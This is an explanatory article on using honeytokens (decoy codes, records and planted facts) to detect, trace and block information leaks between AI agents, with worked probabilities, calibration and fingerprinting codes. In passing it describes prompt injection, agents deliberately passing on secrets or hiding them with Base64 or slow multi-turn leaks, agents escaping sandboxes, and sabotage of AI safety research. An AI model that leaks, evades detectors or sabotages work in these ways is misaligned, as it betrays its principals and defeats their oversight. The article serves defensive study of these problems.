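# Honeytokens for detecting information leaks between AI agents

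## What honeytokens are and how information passes between AI agents

A honeytoken is a piece of decoy data, such as a fake password, an invented customer record or a discount code that no checkout accepts. Its owner plants it among real data and watches for it. Nobody has a legitimate reason to copy, send or use it, so its appearance in the wrong place shows that information has leaked. Many papers call honeytokens canaries.

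Security teams have used honeytokens to catch human intruders and prying employees since at least 2003. Researchers and companies now also plant them around AI agents, which exchange messages, share files and hand work to one another, and can reveal a secret during an ordinary task. Few of them have tested honeytokens on leaks between agents during such tasks, and much of the evidence comes from related cases, such as a single agent that opens files outside its task.

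### Agents that work together

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent in *Trustworthy agents in practice* as an AI model that directs its own work and use of tools. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a human, whereas a chatbot answers a question and stops. The model works inside a harness, which is the set of instructions and guardrails that govern it. Tools such as email or an expenses system let it act, and its environment determines which files and systems it can reach. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for.

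At any given moment, a model can only take into account what fits in its context window, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the documents it has opened and the results its tools have returned. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, text beyond 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) is cut off, so the lead agent starts by saving its plan to a memory outside the window. A memory that several agents can read and write is called a shared memory.

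The lead agent then splits the question into subtasks and creates a subagent for each. Each subtask gets its own context, as the programmer Simon Willison notes on his weblog, so the system as a whole can read far more than one context window could hold. But a subagent starts with only the information it is given. The engineers, whom Willison quotes, advise supplying an objective, an output format and guidance on tools and sources. Forwarding everything is easier than choosing what else the subagent needs, and a good deal of leakage between agents probably starts that way.

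### Why one agent holds what another must not see

A firm might run three agents. Its finance agent works with margins, budgets and the highest price the firm will pay for parts. Its support agent answers customers and can look up their addresses and complaints. Its purchasing agent negotiates with an agent that has a different principal, a supplier, which would benefit if its agent learned that highest price because the firm would then overpay.

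The case for restricting what the firm's own agents share with one another is less obvious, since all three serve the same principal. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 office scenarios, bases it on data minimisation, the legal principle that an organisation should limit even internal sharing to what a task strictly requires. The paper cites Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, the "minimum necessary" standard of the American health-privacy law HIPAA, and Quebec's Law 25 as sources of this principle. Each extra copy of a secret also gives an attacker another place to steal it from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts memory management, tool permissions and delegation among the design choices that limit or increase the risk to private data.

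In the healthcare workflow that motivated the benchmark, a scheduling agent included a patient's complete medical record in a message delegating a verification step to another agent. It then returned an appointment confirmation that would have passed any check of its output.

### What counts as a leak

El Yagoubi and colleagues give a formal definition. Let V be the vault, the set of all sensitive fields in a scenario, and let A be the allowed set, the part of V that the task requires. A leak occurs when, for some field v that is in V but not in A, and for some channel C,

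sim(v, content of C) > τ

where sim measures how closely the content of the channel matches the field in meaning, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set at 0.72. In the median scenario the vault held 29 fields and the allowed set 3. The allowed set can vary by channel, so that a field may pass between two agents and still have no business in a stored file. Among agents with different jobs it has to vary by recipient as well: each recipient has its own allowed set for each task, and a leak is the arrival of anything outside that set.

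Deciding which fields belong in an allowed set takes judgment. For each domain, two specialists rated every field on a four-point scale, and a field entered the set only if both thought it probably or definitely required. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.75 for the corporate scenarios to 0.82 for healthcare, which is good but leaves borderline cases. The paper is also not fully consistent, since one of its tables treats all vault data as off limits for internal traffic, even data in the allowed set. No task requires a honeytoken, so it lies outside the allowed set of every agent that might receive it, and specialists don't have to judge whether sending it was reasonable.

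The definition does not mention intent, and agents come to leak in quite different ways:

- **Careless oversharing.** The scheduling agent had no adversary; it simply sent too much. Knowing the rule is no guarantee against this. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of agents under pressure from other agents, cites earlier work in which agents stated a privacy norm correctly and then broke it in action.
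- **Manipulation by an outsider.** In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent has to process. Anthropic gives the example of an email in the user's inbox that orders the agent to forward the last ten messages to a stranger's address.
- **Deliberate passing-on.** Here the agent sends the item although it has recognised that the recipient should not have it, perhaps because another agent has talked it round. Agents that share channels, tools and credentials have plenty of opportunity to press one another in this way.

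*AgentLeak* sorts its scenarios on a similar scale: no adversary, an adversary who plants content for agents to read, and an adversary who controls a tool or an agent's role. These levels describe the attacker's power, not the agent's intent, so a deliberate leak by an uncompromised agent fits none of them well.

### The channels

A channel is any path by which information moves. *AgentLeak* distinguishes seven, and each has a counterpart in the firm.

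| Channel | What moves through it | In the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Final outputs | The answer that a user receives | The support agent's reply to a customer |
| Inter-agent messages | Requests, delegated tasks, reports | The finance agent tells the purchasing agent its budget |
| Tool inputs | What an agent sends to an outside service | The purchasing agent queries a price-comparison site |
| Tool results | What the service returns | The site's list of offers |
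| Shared memory | Notes that outlast a single task | A common notebook on suppliers |
| Logs | Records of what each agent did, often with its reasoning | The trace that engineers read after a fault |
| Stored files | Reports, spreadsheets, saved records | A quarterly summary on the shared drive |

Most existing safeguards inspect final outputs. In the *AgentLeak* tests, messages between agents leaked information in 68.8% of runs, compared with 27.2% for final outputs. Filters on tool calls can also miss leaks. In the development runs for *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, most leaks by the model Qwen3-32B went directly to a team channel that other agents read immediately, and 44% of its leaks were plain replies at the end of the agent's turn, with no tool call to inspect.

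El Yagoubi and colleagues class inter-agent messages and shared memory as internal channels, and the other five as external. This works for the systems they tested, in which a coordinator and a worker belong to one organisation, but not for the firm's purchasing agent, because its messages to the supplier's agent would count as internal even though they leave the company.

### Where the idea comes from

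Spies used this technique long before it was used on computers. An intelligence service that suspects a leak gives a suspect a false or specially worded secret and waits to see whether it surfaces. British officers called this a barium meal test, and Tom Clancy named it the canary trap in his 1987 novel *Patriot Games*. Map-makers similarly drew nonexistent roads to catch copyists.

Augusto Paes de Barros coined the word honeytoken on a security mailing list on 21 February 2003, to describe information "that shouldn't be flowing over the network". Lance Spitzner (2003) replied the same day with a method. He suggested creating a document titled "payroll", with any content, and adding a tracking number such as 14A8478bG98734T90AAZ for the network monitor to search for. The number has to be unusual enough that ordinary traffic will not contain it.

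Spitzner set the idea out at length that July in an article on the security company Symantec's website (2003). Security researchers already used honeypots, computers with no purpose except to attract intruders, and he described a honeytoken as a honeypot that is not a computer. His best-known example is a hospital database with a bogus record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. Because there is no such patient, an employee who opens the record is most likely looking at records they should not. The definition has hardly changed since. Weinberg (2026), who presents *PHANTOM*, a system for generating convincing decoys, describes honeytokens as digital assets with no legitimate operational purpose.

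The hospital employee gives himself away by opening the record, but a finance agent that reads a decoy in its own files is doing its job. The decoy indicates a leak only if it reaches another agent or a channel where it does not belong.

### Text match and use alarm

Spitzner's article gives an example of each of the two ways a honeytoken can raise an alarm. The first is a text match, which finds the honeytoken's characters in a message, file or prompt. In the example, a defender puts a fake credit card number into a database and adds a one-line rule to the network monitor that raises an alert if those sixteen digits pass by. The second is a use alarm, which is triggered when someone tries to use the honeytoken. In that example, a fake email from the help desk gives the chief financial officer a login for a financial server that is actually a honeypot. Anyone who tries the login has been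 reading the officer's mail.

In *Calibrated Bait*, an economic model of decoys, Gans (2026) is referring to the use alarm when he describes a honeytoken as a fake password or access key "that reveals an intruder when used". Honeywords are also designed around the use alarm. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of AI agents facing decoy credentials, describes honeywords as decoy passwords in a password file, where a thief who cracks the file and tries one exposes the theft.

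A text match works only at a detection point, a place where the defender can search the traffic, and only if the characters stay intact. Ordinary facts are often reworded. For example, a model can reveal a diagnosis by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes", without including the diagnostic code that a search would look for. Codes, keys and account numbers make better honeytokens because a paraphrased password is useless to the person who receives it. A determined leaker can still disguise them. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a study of agents that give away credentials, tests its detectors against secrets written in Base64 (a standard re-encoding of text), reversed, or split across many turns.

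A use alarm works despite all of these disguises, because the recipient has to restore the real string before trying it. It also works where the defender cannot read anything, such as on the supplier's own computers. Weinberg notes that using a stolen credential can expose the thief even when the theft went unseen. However, the alarm does not go off until somebody tries the token, and a cautious recipient may never try it.

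### Detecting, tracing and blocking

Detecting a leak means learning that it happened. Tracing it means learning which holder it came from, so the holders can't all share one decoy. Spitzner suggested putting a different login in each vice-president's mailbox. Blocking a leak means stopping the message before it arrives, so the search for decoys has to run before delivery rather than on the logs afterward.

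*Caught in the Act(ivation)* describes a system that scans each draft reply for honeytokens before returning it. The system also keeps a running estimate of how much secret information the conversation has leaked. When the estimate reaches 90% of a fixed budget, the system removes the suspicious words from the reply, and at 100% it withholds the reply. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) pairs honeytokens with inference hooks, which are checks attached to the model as it runs. It aims to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandbox (the closed environment meant to confine them), rather than agents that leak information to other agents.

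Blocking a message by mistake does more harm than raising a false alarm. If a badly chosen honeytoken turns up by chance in honest traffic, an alarm wastes a few hours of an investigator's time, but a block stops a legitimate message. Filters on real data can also disrupt legitimate work. When El Yagoubi and colleagues masked every field outside the allowed set in messages and memory, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of tasks that the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the lost tasks required agents to share data.

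### A discount code in the wrong message

Suppose the firm's security team invents a discount code, K7Q2-88VD, that no checkout accepts, and puts it in notes that only the finance agent can open. The team records the code, its location and the date in a token register, a protected record of where each honeytoken is. Three weeks later, a text search of the purchasing agent's outgoing message log finds the code in a paragraph about delivery dates sent to the supplier's agent.

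A chance match is very unlikely, because eight characters drawn at random from 26 letters and ten digits allow 36⁸ combinations, about 2.8 trillion. So if the register is right, information from the finance agent's notes has reached the purchasing agent, which was not entitled to it, and then another company. But the register may be incomplete, for example if an engineer once pasted the code into a test script without recording it.

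How the code reached the purchasing agent is still unknown. The finance agent may have put it in a message when delegating a task. The support agent may have relayed it, or the purchasing agent may have found it in shared memory or a log. Somebody may also have set a file permission wrongly, allowing the purchasing agent to open the notes itself, in which case the finance agent passed on nothing.

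The alarm also doesn't establish the agent's motive. Spitzner made the same point about people: an employee caught with a decoy file may be a thief or just confused, and it takes other tools to find out which. The agent would have produced the same eight characters whether it pasted in its whole context to be helpful, obeyed a hidden instruction or meant to favour the supplier. Nor does the alarm show how much leaked. The firm's highest price may have gone out in the same message or an earlier one, or it may never have left the notes. Even if the code had not leaked, the team could not have concluded that the price hadn't either, since an agent can pass on one line of a file and leave out the next.

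If the team had no detection point on the purchasing agent's messages, the first sign of trouble might be somebody at the supplier entering K7Q2-88VD in the firm's web shop. This use alarm would show that the code had left the firm and reached someone willing to try it. It would not show bad faith by the supplier, because a discount code in the other party's message looks like an offer to an agent in the middle of a negotiation.

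## How likely a leak is to touch a decoy, and what an alarm proves

The firm's security team caught the leak only because the leaked lines included its decoy discount code. The chance of detection therefore depends on how many decoys there are and how the leaker chooses what to send. An alarm is stronger evidence of a leak when innocent messages rarely trigger one.

### One leaked item

Suppose the support agent can open m real customer records and k invented ones, and one of these records turns up in a message to the purchasing agent. If every record was equally likely to leak, this one is a decoy with probability k/(m + k). The search still has to notice it, and fails with probability β, the miss rate. The chance of detection is therefore

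k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

Chauhan and Revankar give this formula in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* for an attacker who picks one of several credentials that an agent can see. They also warn against counting k decoys as k chances of catching the leak, which would give 1 − βᵏ. The search checks a single leaked string only once, however many other decoys are in the file.

With 95 real customer records and 5 decoys, a single leaked record has a 5% chance of being a decoy. To raise that to 50%, the firm would need as many decoys as real records.

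Passwords allow a much better ratio. In *Honeywords*, Juels and Rivest (2013) proposed that a login system store 20 scrambled passwords for each account, one real and 19 decoys called honeywords. In the formula, m is 1 and k is 19, so a thief who unscrambles them all and tries one at random sets off the alarm 95% of the time. The login server does not store which password is real. It sends the position of the submitted password to a separate machine, the honeychecker, which stores only the position of each user's real password, so a thief who breaks into the honeychecker alone gets no passwords.

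Honest users never see the honeywords, because they type their own passwords. Agents, however, read whatever is in their files, so 19 invented customers for every real one would make the finance agent's sales totals useless.

### Many leaked items

If s records leak at random, the chance that none of them is a decoy is

C(m, s) / C(m + k, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items out of n. The top line counts the selections that contain only real records, and the bottom line counts all selections.

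If 20 records leak at random from a set of 95 real records and 5 decoys, the first decoy has an 80 in 100 chance of not being leaked. If it isn't leaked, the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on down to 76 in 96 for the fifth. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 0.32 chance that the leak misses every decoy, so it includes at least one about 68% of the time.

| Records leaked | Chance of touching a decoy, 5 decoys | With 10 decoys |
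|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 40% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% |
| 20 | 68% | 89% |
| 50 | 97% | 99.9% |

These figures assume that the search finds every leaked decoy. A leak that contains several decoys gives the search several chances only if it misses each one independently. Misses aren't independent if, for example, the whole batch is converted to Base64, which hides every decoy at once. With β at 0.5, the chance of catching the twenty-record leak is 41% if misses are independent and 34% if the search finds either all the decoys or none.

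### When the leaker does not choose at random

Both formulas assume that a decoy is as likely to leak as a real record. If the leaker is instead w times as likely to take a given decoy as a given real record, the chance that a single leaked record is a decoy becomes kw/(m + kw). With 5 decoys among 100 records, a leaker that mostly recognises the decoys (w = 0.1) takes one only 0.5% of the time. If the decoys are ten times as attractive as real records (w = 10), the figure rises to 34%. Spitzner's bogus hospital record for John F. Kennedy attracts nosy employees in this way.

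Juels and Rivest measure how well decoy passwords, or honeywords, blend in by a thief's chance of picking the real password. A method of generating honeywords is ε-flat if no thief's chance exceeds ε, so a thief who tries one password is caught with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They consider even a 25% chance of detection useful, because a thief with a whole password file will want to use many accounts. At that rate, a thief who tries five accounts has a 76% chance of setting off at least one alarm.

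Even convincing decoys can fail if nearby information reveals which credential is real. For example, when a configuration file shows which key the database tool uses, an attacker can take only that key, and the chance of touching a decoy falls from k/(m + k) to zero. The prototype in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* therefore keeps the real credentials in a separate table for the software that runs the tools, and puts the honeytokens in the text that the model reads. A leaker that expects decoys can also pass on less, which makes the problem a game in which each side's best strategy depends on the other's.

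An agent that has never heard of decoys may also never touch one, because its task doesn't involve them. The scheduling agent that sent out a patient's complete medical record was dealing with a real patient, so no number of invented patients would have caught the leak. A single decoy field inside the record, such as a made-up insurance reference, would have gone out with the rest. For careless leaks, the placement of decoys probably matters more than their number, and the best place is inside whatever agents tend to copy whole.

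### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the firm's agents send a million messages, and 100 of them each leak twenty customer records. The search catches 68 of these leaks. If the false-alarm rate α is 0.001, the other 999,900 messages raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only 68 of the roughly 1,068 alarms, or about 6%, are real.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, puts this in general form. If π is the share of messages that leak and d is the chance of detecting a leak, then

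P(leak, given an alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

Catching more leaks would raise the share of real alarms only slightly, from 6% to 9% if the search found all 100. Cutting α to a tenth instead would raise it to 40%, and cutting α to a hundredth would raise it to 87%. Axelsson (1999) likewise argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits the performance of software that watches computer systems for intruders.

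Published tests often hide the problem of false alerts because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of software that looks for compromised or abnormal agents in records of their actions. Between 16% and 86% of the test samples were attacks or anomalies. One detector they trained ranked a random attack above a random innocent session 88% of the time, but it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every true one if 2% of sessions contained attacks.

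Most flags from human reviewers would also be false alarms if sabotage were rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors thought sabotage at least 50% likely in 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 harmless ones. At these rates, if 1% of assignments involved sabotage, only 1.6% of flags would be correct.

The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that there was no leak. If the security team thinks there is a 50% chance that a message contains twenty of the customer records, and the search finds no decoy in it, that probability drops only to 24%.

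### Random strings and plausible facts

An exact search for a random string almost never raises a false alarm by chance. A message of 2,000 characters has about 2,000 places where the eight characters of K7Q2-88VD could begin. Even if the whole message were random, the probability of a match would be 2,000 divided by 2.8 trillion, or about 7 in 10 billion. A million innocent messages would produce 0.0007 false alarms on average, compared with 68 real ones.

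The remaining false alarms come from innocent copies, such as a backup or the engineer's unrecorded test script. The string's length doesn't affect these, and the team can learn their rate only by counting them. Ten such alarms per million messages would bring the share of real alarms back down to 87%.

A decoy can also be a planted fact, such as a line in the finance notes saying that the firm will close its Leeds warehouse in March. This kind of leak can be detected even when reworded, for example as "Leeds shuts in the spring". But an innocent agent could write something similar because it guessed, or because the firm really is discussing its warehouses, and no formula gives the probability of such a match. The search also has to score how close a message is to the planted fact, instead of looking for exact characters, and somebody has to decide how high a score triggers an alarm.

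### Setting the threshold by conformal calibration

Split conformal calibration derives the threshold from a sample of innocent messages. The version for spotting outliers, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain, works like this:

1. Choose a score that is higher the more suspicious a message looks.
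2. Collect n innocent messages that played no part in building the score.
3. Score them all and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Pick an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm for any new message that scores above it.

With 999 innocent messages and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. A new innocent message from the same source is equally likely to score in any of 1,000 positions among the old scores, and 10 of those positions are above the threshold. So a new innocent message raises an alarm at most 1% of the time, regardless of how good the score is.

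Low false-alarm rates require a lot of data. For α = 0.001, the team needs at least 999 innocent messages, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the highest score among them. For one false alarm in a million, it needs at least 999,999. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the same limit as a p-value, the probability that an innocent message would look at least this suspicious. They add one to the number of calibration messages that look at least as suspicious and divide the total by n + 1, so the p-value can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1).

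The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration samples the team might have drawn. With 999 messages and α = 0.001, about one sample in seven gives a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is more than double the target. Bates and colleagues offer a stricter method whose guarantee holds for all but a small fraction of samples. The team can choose that fraction, but the method sometimes catches fewer outliers.

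Calibration also does not ensure that the search will catch any leaks. A score made of random numbers would have the same guarantee after calibration and miss nearly every leak. The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes, for example because the firm switches to a new model or gives its agents new tasks.

### A test of calibrated honeytokens

Chauhan and Revankar combined this calibration with a generator of fake credentials. For each credential format, the generator counts how often one character follows another in real examples, adds random noise to the counts, and draws new strings from the noisy table. The noise provides differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any single real credential can influence the table. It does not prove that the decoys look real, so the researchers also tested character frequencies, formats and digit patterns, and trained a small neural network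 to tell fakes from real credentials.

On a small set of scenarios, the search caught 99% of single leaked honeytokens with or without calibration, so β in the detection formula was about 0.01. Coverage, which should correspond to the share of innocent outputs that raise no alarm, was 98.4% without calibration and 99.8% with it, against a target of 99%. The main benefit of calibration was that nobody had to tune the threshold by hand.

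The results were much worse on prompts from public benchmarks in which an outsider tries to extract credentials from a single agent. The table gives the researchers' figures for attacks caught and false alarms. The last column applies Bayes' rule to these figures, assuming one attack in 10,000 prompts.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
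| Text search for honeytokens | 30% | 0% | Unknown |
| Filter on incoming text | 60% | 15% | 0.04% |
| Honeytokens plus input filter | 82% | 15% | 0.05% |
| Activation probe | 88% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Full system | 94% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state before the model writes its answer, so encoding the output does not affect it. It requires access to the model's internals, which the providers of most commercial models do not give. The full system combines the probe, the honeytokens and the running estimate of leaked information.

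The honeytoken search caught the fewest attacks of any detector in the table, probably because many attacks disguised the credential or extracted one that was not a decoy. But it was the only detector with no false alarms. It raised none on 1,000 innocent prompts, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. If the rate were that high, only 1% of its alarms would be real. For long random strings, the calculation from their length is therefore better evidence of a low α than this test.

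The honeytoken search rarely detected slow leaks. The researchers wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, in which an attacker drew out secrets a little at a time. The search detected 6% of these conversations, and the running estimate detected 90%. The researchers call these results preliminary. Their prototype does not check the structured inputs that agents send to tools, which is where real agents mostly use credentials. None of the tests involved one agent leaking to another.

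### Questioning a recipient

The firm cannot search the messages or memory of the supplier's agent, but it can ask it questions. The security team could list 100 towns where the firm could plausibly open its next depot, draw one at random, and plant it in the finance notes as the chosen site. The other 99 would stay out of every file. Later, someone would ask the supplier's agent the same question about each town and rank the towns by how strongly the agent favours them.

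If the planted town comes first, the p-value is 0.01. Even if the agent has received nothing, the random draw had one chance in 100 of picking whichever town tops the list. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) prove in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that the chance of the planted item landing among the top r of N candidates by luck is at most r/N. The proof requires a random draw that had no influence on the model, but it assumes nothing about how the model works.

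The ranking idea goes back to Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, who wanted to know whether language models memorise secrets from their training text. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to the text and ranked all billion possible numbers by how likely the trained model found them. The planted number came first. They defined a measure called exposure:

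exposure = log₂ N − log₂ rank

The maximum exposure for a billion candidates is about 30. Exposure is the p-value (rank/N) on a logarithmic scale, so ranking first among 100 gives an exposure of 6.6. Researchers still use the measure, but *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) cautions that a model can rank the right code first and still not produce it when asked.

This is a problem with the supplier's agent, which returns text and not probabilities. In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) used a test that needs only text. They trained a model on 1,000 documents about the Heritage Pie, an invented Argentine dish containing pheasant, okra and papaya, then asked it about the dish 100 times and counted the correct answers. The model got 76.5% of the details right, almost 16 standard deviations above the score for randomly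 drawn alternatives.

These experiments all concern facts that a model learned in training. The rule r/N also applies to a fact that an agent received in a message, because the proof does not depend on how the agent got the fact. The success rates may differ, because an agent with the fact in its context window should recall it more easily but may also have instructions not to discuss it.

The test can be unreliable if the team picks a town because it sounds convincing, since the agent might favour that town for the same reason, or if the planted fact spreads by another route. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that was not trained on the Harry Potter books but would still favour the name "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne", because many other web pages mention Harry Potter. Similarly, an estate agent who hears about the depot might mention it online, where the supplier's AI agent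 could read it.

The probability that the supplier's agent has the firm's information also depends on how common leaks are, so a p-value of 0.01 does not make it 99%. If only one such agent in 10,000 has received a leak, ranking the planted fact first among 100 raises the probability to about 1%. Three facts from separate random draws, all ranked first, would raise it to 99%. Testing many suppliers weakens the evidence. With twenty innocent suppliers and one fact each, the chance that at least one ranks the planted fact first is 18%. If an agent answers "I don't know" to all 100 questions, the towns tie and the team learns nothing.

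## Tracing a leak to the agent it came from

To trace a leak to one holder, the defender gives each holder a different version of the decoy and records in the token register which version each one received.

### A different version for each holder

The canary trap in Clancy's novel gives each copy of a report a different combination of paragraph versions. Six versions of each of four summary paragraphs allow 6⁴ = 1,296 different copies, far more than the 96 that circulate in the story. Leakers usually quote only a fragment, so the trap has to work on fragments too. One quoted paragraph narrows the 96 copies to about 16, and two narrow them to two or three. Three can always identify a single copy if the author plans for it, for example by choosing the version of the fourth paragraph based on the versions of the first three.

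Tracing a leak is much easier with random strings, because the firm can give every agent its own code. If the finance, support and purchasing agents all need the same price list, each opens a separate copy containing a different code.

The code identifies its holder only if it survives copying. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an unknown AI agent to the account that runs it. Somebody plants a signal, or canary, in what the agent reads, and the agent's vendor searches its logs for that signal. The paper distinguishes lexical canaries, which are exact strings, from semantic canaries, which a classifier recognises by their meaning, style or structure. The firm could use semantic canaries by naming a different town as the site of the next depot in each agent's notes. "They're expanding into Hull" would then point to one agent even though no string matches, but a classifier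 can name the wrong agent.

### When suspects hold the same real data

Sometimes the only leaked items are real records that several suspects were entitled to hold. Panagiotis Papadimitriou and Hector Garcia-Molina (2011) worked out how to divide suspicion in this case in *Data Leakage Detection*. In their model, a distributor hands data to recipients and later finds some of it where it should not be. They call the recipients agents, but they mean people and companies, not AI models. The probability that recipient i is guilty is

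Pr(Gᵢ | S) = 1 − ∏ (1 − (1 − p)/|Vₜ|), multiplied over every item t in S ∩ Rᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the set of leaked items that the distributor found.
- Rᵢ is the set of items that recipient i received, so S ∩ Rᵢ contains the leaked items that i held.
- Gᵢ is the event that i leaked at least one item in S.
- |Vₜ| is the number of recipients who held item t.
- p is the probability that an item got out without any recipient's help, for example because somebody guessed it.

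The probability that one of the holders leaked item t is 1 − p. Under the model, each of the |Vₜ| holders is equally likely to be the source, so each has a probability of (1 − p)/|Vₜ| of having leaked that item. Multiplying the probabilities that recipient i did not leak each item gives the probability that i leaked none of them.

Suppose p is 0.2 and two items leak, one held by both A and B and the other only by A. For the shared item, each agent has a 0.4 probability of being the source. For the other item, A's probability is 0.8. A's score is therefore 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.88, and B's is 0.40. The scores can add up to more than 1 because both agents may have leaked.

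A fake item makes the result clearer because nobody else has it or can guess it. If A's unshared item were an invented record with a random reference number, p for that item would be almost zero and A's score would rise to almost 1.

B's score would stay at 0.40, however, because the formula treats each leaked item as a separate event. If A certainly leaked one item, it probably leaked the other too. The assumption of separate events is especially doubtful for an AI agent that pastes its whole context into a message, leaking everything at once. If A and B both held the same ten leaked records, the formula would give each a score of 0.994, although the distributor has no evidence to choose between them. The scores are more useful for ranking suspects than as literal probabilities.

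### Deciding who gets which items

The distributor can make later tracing easier by reducing the overlap between recipients. Papadimitriou and Garcia-Molina measure it by dividing the number of items each recipient shares with every other by the number it holds, and adding up the results:

Σᵢ (1/|Rᵢ|) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Rᵢ ∩ Rⱼ|

How far the distributor can lower this total depends on what the recipients ask for. When some ask for a sample, such as any 500 customer records, the distributor can give each of them the records that the fewest others hold, or keep the largest overlap between any two recipients as small as possible.

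Other recipients need particular records, such as every customer in Leeds. The distributor can't change which real records they get, so it can only add fakes. Giving each new fake to the recipient for whom it lowers the total most works better than picking a recipient at random. For example, suppose one recipient holds four records and another holds 40, including the same four. A fake lowers the total by 0.2 if it goes to the recipient with four records, but by only 0.002 if it goes to the one with 40.

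An AI agent usually needs particular records, because its task determines what it has to read. The distributor therefore has to tell agents apart mainly by the fake records it gives them, and it has to limit the number of fakes because they can spoil the agents' work.

### Recipients who compare copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can find the differences and remove them. If the finance and support agents compare their price lists, only the discount codes will differ. An agent might also remove the codes without meaning to hide anything, for example by merging two reports and keeping only what appears in both.

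Researchers who study fingerprinting for films and documents have worked on this problem since the 1990s. They treat each copy as a string of 0s and 1s. In a text, 0 and 1 could stand for two wordings of a sentence. The researchers usually make the marking assumption, which is that colluders can write anything where their copies differ but must keep the symbol where all their copies agree.

*An Asymmetric Fingerprinting Scheme based on Tardos Codes* (2010) describes the ideal, a totally c-secure code, which always identifies at least one member of any group of up to c colluders and never an innocent recipient. Dan Boneh and James Shaw proved that no such code of 0s and 1s exists when c is greater than 1. To see why, suppose a leaked copy has, at every position, the symbol that at least two of the firm's three agents (finance, support and purchasing) hold. Any two of them could have made it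 together, because it matches them wherever they agree. Each agent is innocent if the other two made it, so no accusation is certain.

Boneh and Shaw therefore settled for c-secure codes, which keep the probability of accusing an innocent recipient below a chosen limit ε. These codes guarantee catching at least one colluder, but not all of them.

Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, made these codes much shorter by using more randomness. The version in common use now works like this:

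1. For each position, the defender draws a secret probability.
2. Each recipient independently gets a 1 at that position with that probability, and otherwise a 0.
3. After a leak, the defender gives each recipient points for every position where its symbol matches the leaked copy and takes points away where it doesn't. A match on a rare symbol earns more.
4. The defender accuses anyone whose total exceeds a threshold.

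An innocent recipient's symbols are related to the leaked copy only through the secret probabilities, so its points average to zero. The colluders had to build the leaked copy from their own symbols, so their combined total grows with the length of the code.

The length needed for the Boneh–Shaw code grows with the fourth power of the number of colluders, and for the Tardos code with the square. Doubling the number of colluders therefore makes the Boneh–Shaw code 16 times as long and the Tardos code 4 times as long. Tardos also proved that no code can do better than the square, but the constant multiplying the square could still be reduced. *PSUM* (2017) gives the original constant as 100. *Nearest neighbor decoding for Tardos fingerprinting codes* (2019) reports that later work reduced it to π²/2, or about 4.9, and then to 2 with better methods of tracing.

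*The Blob* (2020) gives the length for the constant π²/2 as

L ≈ (π²/2) c² ln(U/P)

where U is the number of recipients and P is the probability of any false accusation. If colluders can also erase a fraction of the marks on which their copies agree, the length grows by a factor of 1/(1 − fraction)². The table applies this to 100 agents and a 0.1% risk of false accusation. The formula is an approximation for large groups, and small ones need somewhat more.

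| Colluders | Positions needed | If half the agreed marks are erased |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 227 | 909 |
| 5 | 1,420 | 5,681 |
| 10 | 5,681 | 22,726 |

Seven positions are enough to give 100 agents different copies if none of them collude. Collusion-secure codes can need a few hundred marks, which would fit in a large database but not in a three-paragraph message. A paraphrase that erases 90% of the marks multiplies the required code length by 100. Collusion-secure codes are probably impractical for ordinary traffic between agents.

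### When the sender could be the leaker

These methods all depend on the sender being honest. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *AuditShare*, object that a sender who knows which version each recipient holds can frame a recipient by leaking that recipient's version. Backes, Grimm and Kate (2014), in *Lime*, point out that any guilty recipient can therefore claim to have been framed.

AuditShare, a system for sharing personal records, prevents this by keeping the sender from knowing who got which fake:

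1. The sender invents two fake records for each real one and makes two packets, each containing the real record and one of the fakes.
2. The recipient takes one packet by oblivious transfer, a cryptographic protocol that hides the recipient's choice from the sender and the contents of the other packet from the recipient.
3. A notary receives hashes of the packets (short codes computed from their contents, which do not reveal them) and the recipient's choices. The notary checks that they fit together and keeps a signed certificate, so neither side can later deny what it sent or received.

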